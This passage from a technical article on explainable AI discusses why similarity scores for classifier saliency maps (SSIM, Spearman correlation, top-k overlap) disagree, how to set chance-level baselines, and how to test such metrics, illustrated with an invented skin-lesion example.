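| High top-k overlap, low Spearman | Noise reshuffled the background; the background changed systematically | Leave out the top pixels, average the rest over blocks and correlate again. A clearly negative result means the background reversed |
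| High SSIM, low Spearman | A quiet or blank background raises SSIM; whole areas changed sign | Compute SSIM for unrelated images, and compare signed with absolute Spearman |
| High Spearman, low SSIM | An outlier stretched one map's scale; the scores changed unevenly but kept their order; shared zeros raise Spearman | Clip both maps before scaling them and recompute SSIM. Drop the shared zeros and recompute Spearman |
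| All low | The explanation really changed; the same pattern moved with the image; noise hides a shared pattern | Realign the maps, then average over blocks |
| All high | The explanation stayed the same; the method draws a similar map whatever the image or the network | Compare maps of unrelated images, and maps from a trained and a random network |

The sign-flip explanation applies only if the program computed SSIM on signed maps without min-max normalisation.

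### Running the checks

To tell which row of the table applies, readers first need a reference level, which is the score each metric gives to maps of unrelated images. They can estimate it by pairing unrelated images from the same collection, computing their maps with the same network, method and scaling, and scoring each pair as if it were the "before" and "after" maps of one image. A few hundred pairs give a distribution of scores as well as an average.

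Random noise is a poor substitute for unrelated images as a baseline. In the gaze benchmark described earlier, Bylinskii and colleagues included a "permutation control", which predicts where people look in one photograph from the gaze map of another. Compared with a chance map, this control raised Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.20 and AUC from 0.50 to 0.68, but SIM only from 0.33 to 0.34. Using noise as the baseline would therefore overstate agreement much more on some metrics than on others.

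With $s$ for the observed score, $s_0$ for the reference level and $s_1$ for the best score one could expect, a common scale is

$$s' = \frac{s-s_0}{s_1-s_0}$$

*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) rescales gaze scores in this way, with 0 for a model that uses only people's bias towards the centre and 1 for a gold standard. It stresses that the result depends on choosing the right baseline. For saliency maps of a classifier, $s_1$ could be the score between two runs on the unchanged image. This score is 1 for a plain gradient but lower for LIME, which samples at random. If the method multiplies by the image, $s_0$ should come from a random network and the same image, because using two different photographs would make $s_0$ too low.

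Spearman correlation has to be the raw value here, because a rescaled one can look high and lead the reader to the wrong row.

Computing the rank correlation on both signed and absolute scores takes little extra computation. If the absolute correlation is high and the signed correlation is low, the same pixels still have the large scores, but many have changed sign. The evidence could have really changed, or the absolute correlation may be high only because the image's brightness pattern survived, as in the randomisation test. Comparing the result with the random-network reference distinguishes these two explanations.

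Dropping only the pixels that are zero in both maps removes the shared zeros, but it also changes the correlation expected by chance. Suppose two unrelated maps each contain half zeros and half ones. A quarter of the pixels drop out, and among the rest, a zero in one map is always paired with a one in the other, which makes the correlation −0.5. The reference pairs therefore need to be masked in the same way.

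Realignment also needs a control, because rotating a map back blurs it. One can rotate the first map and then rotate it back, leaving the image unchanged, and compare the result with the original map. Any loss of similarity comes from interpolation. When the displacement is unknown, a program can try many shifts and keep the best match. This search also raises the scores of unrelated maps, so unrelated maps used for comparison need the same search.

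For top-k overlap, a curve over many values of $k$ is much more informative than a single value, especially if the chance level is plotted with it. Bok and colleagues found low Jaccard overlap between different models' maps at every cutoff up to the top 20% of pixels. But a Jaccard index of 0.1 is about twenty times the chance level when $k$ covers the top 1% of pixels, and slightly below chance when it covers the top 20%. Publishing the whole curve also prevents anyone from reporting only the most flattering $k$.

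Averaging over blocks of growing size shows whether pixel noise hides a pattern that the maps share. When the pattern is broad and each map is half noise, as in the earlier model, averaging over $b \times b$ blocks divides the noise variance by $b^2$, and the Pearson correlation between the maps becomes

$$r_b = \frac{b^2}{b^2+1}$$

For normally distributed scores, averaging over blocks raises the Spearman correlation from 0.48 for single pixels to 0.79 with 2 × 2 blocks and 0.94 with 4 × 4 blocks. If the important region has moved, the correlation stays low until the blocks are large enough to contain both its old and new positions. Very large blocks leave few values to correlate, since a 224 × 224 map has only 49 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. Bok and colleagues made their maps coarser by keeping the maximum in each block, but this preserves isolated spikes, so averaging is better for this check.

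Finally, it helps to look at the scores of individual pairs. Bok and colleagues found high rank correlations for some images and negative ones for others, which the average would have hidden. A plot of SSIM against Spearman correlation, with one point per pair, shows whether the two metrics disagree on most pairs or only on a few extreme ones.

### A worked case

Suppose a network classifies photographs of skin lesions. One photograph shows a mole and, near the edge, part of a paper ruler. The network labels it melanoma, and the label stays the same after a researcher adds faint camera noise. The researcher computes a plain gradient map for each version and sums the absolute values over the three colour channels, so each map has 50,176 scores, one per pixel. The maps are invented, and the similarity scores come from applying the formulas given earlier to them.

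SSIM is 0.82, raw Spearman correlation is 0.12 and the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels is 0. Someone who computed only one of these metrics would call the explanation stable if it was SSIM, or completely changed if it was the overlap.

We can rule out several causes of the split. The scores are absolute values, so their signs can't flip. No score is exactly zero, and no two are tied. The camera didn't move, so the maps don't need realigning.

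The researcher then compares maps of different patients' lesions. SSIM averages 0.69 for these unrelated pairs, while Spearman correlation and the top-1,000 overlap are both about 0. On a common scale where unrelated pairs average 0 and identical maps score 1, the SSIM of 0.82 becomes (0.82 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69) = 0.42. Most, but not all, of the apparent similarity comes from the low-saliency background.

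Spearman correlation stays at about 0.12 after averaging over 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 blocks. It would have risen if noise had been hiding a broad pattern common to both backgrounds. The small positive value must therefore have another source, which the overlap curve shows.

| k | Top-k overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

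Both maps have nearly the same top 2,000 pixels, which lie in two patches of 1,024 pixels each, one covering the mole and the other the ruler. Before the noise, the mole's scores average 0.95 and the ruler's 0.75. Afterwards, the averages are swapped. The scores outside the patches are unrelated noise, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At $k$ = 4,000 the overlap falls again because nearly half of the selected pixels come from outside the patches.

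The network's two main regions stayed where they were but swapped first and second place. Whether that counts as instability depends on how the map is used. For a dermatologist who looks only at the brightest spot, the explanation is unstable, because that spot is the mole on the first map and the ruler on the second. An engineer who wants to know whether the ruler influences the network would see cause for concern in both maps, because the ruler accounts for 24% of the total saliency before the noise and 31% after it.

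One pair can't show how common the swap is. Suppose the researcher repeats the test on 200 photographs. In 140 of them the mole stays ahead and the top-1,000 overlap is about 0.92, and in the other 60 the regions swap and the overlap is 0. The mean overlap is 0.64, which isn't close to the value for any of the photographs. It is much more useful to report that the leading region changed in 30% of cases.

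### One score, several or an average

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* chooses the score by data type, using SSIM for images and rank correlation for tables. Its stated reason for using ranks is that they don't depend on scale and emphasise relative importance. A fixed rule is simple and prevents researchers from trying several scores and publishing the best one. But a single rule for images treats a grainy gradient map and a smooth Grad-CAM map alike, although their chance levels differ. Rank correlation also varies widely by chance when a table has few features. Two of the four tables in that study have only seven, so the rank correlation of two unrelated explanations would have a standard deviation of about 0.41.

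Another approach is to choose a metric by what the map is for. Subhash and colleagues recommend top-k intersection when only the most important features matter. For gaze maps, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or Pearson correlation when a benchmark rewards models for capturing people's general viewing habits, and KL divergence or information gain when models output probabilities. The same reasoning suggests the following choices for a classifier's saliency maps.

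| Use of the map | What has to stay the same | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to take a tissue sample | The place of the strongest region | Top-k overlap, with k close to the area of the sample |
| Checking for a cue the network should ignore | The cue's share of the saliency | That share, measured inside an outline of the cue |
| Ranking parts of an image | The order of the parts | Spearman or Kendall correlation of segment averages |
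| Inspecting a heat map by eye | The pattern on the screen | SSIM of the maps as displayed, with its reference level |

The second row needs none of the three usual scores. The last row has the weakest support, because the studies of human judgement described earlier didn't test SSIM on such maps. Choosing a score by how the maps will be used is also difficult for benchmark publishers, who can't know every reader's purpose.

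That is a good reason to report the components separately. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that SSIM, rank correlation and top-k overlap show how an explanation changed, while a single number shows only that it did. Separate scores keep more information, but they don't identify a cause by themselves, as the misreading of LIME's rescaled correlation showed. Without reference levels for the three scores, readers can also quote whichever one supports their view.

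Despite this argument, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use their unweighted composite to name the most stable method. Averaging is justified in other fields when several tests measure the same quantity with independent errors, because the errors partly cancel in the mean. It also produces the single ranking needed for a leaderboard.

The justification fails here because much of the error is systematic. A quiet background always pushes SSIM up, and averaging over more pairs won't remove that bias. The scores also measure different quantities. In the skin example, they respond to the background's texture, the order of all the pixels and the identity of the leading region.

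The average is even harder to interpret when the measures have different chance levels. Tan averages top-25% agreement, Spearman correlation and Pearson correlation to measure how well a network has learned to reproduce saliency maps. Chance gives 0.25 for the first and 0 for the two correlations, so the average expected by chance is 0.083. For LIME, the average was 0.103 with ten samples, only slightly above chance, and 0.341 with 30 samples, about three times as high. Rescaling top-25% agreement so that chance is 0 changes the two averages to about 0.02 and 0.28, a ratio of roughly fifteen.

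In the skin example, the composite of SSIM, rescaled Spearman correlation and top-1,000 Jaccard index is (0.82 + 0.56 + 0)/3 = 0.46, barely above the chance level of 0.40 for maps from unrelated patients. If the researcher had chosen the top 2,000 pixels instead, the Jaccard index would be 0.95 and the composite 0.78, and the same pair of maps would appear stable.

Equal weights don't give the scores equal influence, because a score that varies widely between methods affects the ranking more than one that hardly varies. On ImageNet, FASS ranks GradientSHAP above LIME, although LIME does slightly better on both rank correlation and top-100 overlap. GradientSHAP leads only because of its higher SSIM, and LIME would overtake it only if SSIM's weight fell below about 6%, with the rest divided equally. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that some applications may need other weights. They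 leave to future work the study of when the components disagree, which could inform the weights.

If one method leads on every component, as Grad-CAM does in FASS, it ranks first under any positive weights, and the composite adds nothing to the ranking. The composite matters only when the components disagree, and then the result depends on the weights. If benchmark designers have to publish a composite, they could at least subtract the chance levels first and show how the order changes with other weights. Anyone with a particular decision in mind would do better to choose the score that fits it before running the test, and to report the other scores as well.

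Research on gaze maps has also reduced disagreement by adapting the map to the score. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) starts from a model's probability that people will look at each place and derives a different map for each score. For AUC it spreads the values evenly over the scale, and for shuffled AUC it first divides out the centre bias. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* reports that scores which had ranked the models inconsistently became highly correlated after it turned the maps into probabilistic models. This method doesn't transfer directly to classifiers, because their saliency values aren't probabilities and there is no recorded gaze to fit them to. But it suggests that some split results come from the format of the maps rather than their content.

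### Testing a score before using it

Researchers usually adopt a similarity score because earlier papers used it. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) tested several scores before choosing one. They needed a distance between two saliency maps to check whether networks trained on different parts of a dataset produce the same explanation for the same image.

Fel and colleagues considered SSIM, Spearman correlation, earth mover's distance, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, and the sums of absolute and squared pixel differences. For two top-k sets of equal size, the Dice coefficient equals the share of features the sets have in common. They ran two sanity checks on each measure, one for spatial correlation and one for noise. They then chose one minus the absolute value of Spearman correlation, because they reasoned that attribution amounts to ranking features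 and because earlier work had made the same choice. They still describe measuring the similarity between explanations as an open problem.

The absolute value in this distance is questionable, because a map and its exact reversal have a correlation of −1 and therefore a distance of 0, as if they were identical. The earlier maps with the same top 2% and a reversed background are only 0.12 apart, whereas two unrelated maps are almost 1 apart.

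Fel and colleagues built two measures on this distance. Mean generalisability is $\mathrm{MeGe} = 1/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance between maps when both networks classify the image correctly. Relative consistency (ReCo) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a cutoff on the distance separates those pairs of maps from pairs where only one network is right. To test the measures, they added noise to the weights in up to 30% of a network's layers, or trained it with up to 30% wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased.

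That is encouraging, but the complete measures were tested with only one distance, so the result can't show that SSIM or top-k overlap would have done worse. The published numbers also don't quite fit the definitions. If the distance is between 0 and 1, MeGe can't be below 0.5, yet the plain gradient scores 0.40 and SmoothGrad 0.36 on ImageNet. The calculation must have used a different scale from the published one.

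Gradient times input scored higher than the plain gradient on MeGe (0.50 against 0.40) but slightly lower on ReCo (0.17 against 0.20). Its maps were more alike but no better at separating the two kinds of pairs. Fel and colleagues attribute the higher MeGe to the multiplication by the image.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers also have to assess a questionnaire without knowing the true answers. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

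$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An $\alpha$ of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and an $\alpha$ of 0 means the rankings are random. Tomsett and colleagues also correlated different metrics to see whether they measured the same thing.

They applied these tests to measures of faithfulness, using one network trained on CIFAR-10. The measures could be unreliable from image to image and did not all capture the same underlying property. Their scores also changed with details such as whether a deleted pixel was replaced with the average colour or a random one. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) takes the same approach and adds that a metric should ideally rank the methods identically on every image, because this makes it easier to choose a method for future work.

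The procedure would also work for stability scores, using FASS's published scores for each image. But a high $\alpha$ would not be enough to show that a metric measures stability, because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If SSIM mostly reflected how little noise each method leaves in the background, it could rank the methods the same way on every image and still be a poor measure of stability.

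To test a score's validity, researchers need changes of known size. In real saliency maps, they could move the hot spot by 5, 10 and 20 pixels, swap the two strongest regions, add noise only to the background, or multiply one pixel by ten. A score meant for choosing a biopsy site should fall steadily as the hot spot moves and hardly change when one pixel is multiplied. A score meant for detecting any change in the ranking should also change when background noise is added. Bylinskii and colleagues systematically varied gaze maps in this way. They also describe earlier work by Emami and Hoberock, who preferred the score that best separated human gaze maps from random ones. That criterion is weaker, because a score can meet it perfectly and still miss a swap between two regions.

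### When all the scores agree

High values on every score, well above their reference levels, are good evidence that the map stayed the same, but not that it is faithful to the network, as the earlier example of the unchanging bullseye showed. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested another method with an unchanging map, Fake-CAM, whose map is always 0 in the top left corner and 1 everywhere else.

The unrelated-image check identifies Fake-CAM, because Fake-CAM's maps are as similar for different photographs as for slightly altered copies of the same one. An edge detector would pass a stability test even with proper reference levels, because its maps differ between photographs but barely change when a photograph barely changes. Tomsett and colleagues use one as a baseline because its output resembles many saliency maps but doesn't depend on the network. Replacing the network's weights with random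 ones would reveal this, since the edge detector's maps would stay the same.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a stability measure that includes the network's behaviour. They use each saliency map to predict how the class score changes near its image, then compare the predictions from two neighbouring images at the point halfway between them. The difference between the predictions, divided by the distance between the images, is low for a stable and sensible explanation. On 50 photographs with random changes, Fake-CAM averaged 3.70, the worst of nine methods, while the plain gradient averaged 0.00. The usual measure, which is based only on how much the map changes, had given Fake-CAM a perfect score.

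Faithfulness tests can also be misleading. One such test hides low-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's confidence drops. Fake-CAM got the best possible result because its map marks almost nothing as unimportant, so the test hid almost nothing. Fake-CAM ranked last when Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels instead.

In the skin example, stable maps would not show whether the model relies on the ruler. Even if the ruler had the same saliency in all 200 photographs, the researcher would still have to cover it with plausible skin and see whether the melanoma score falls.
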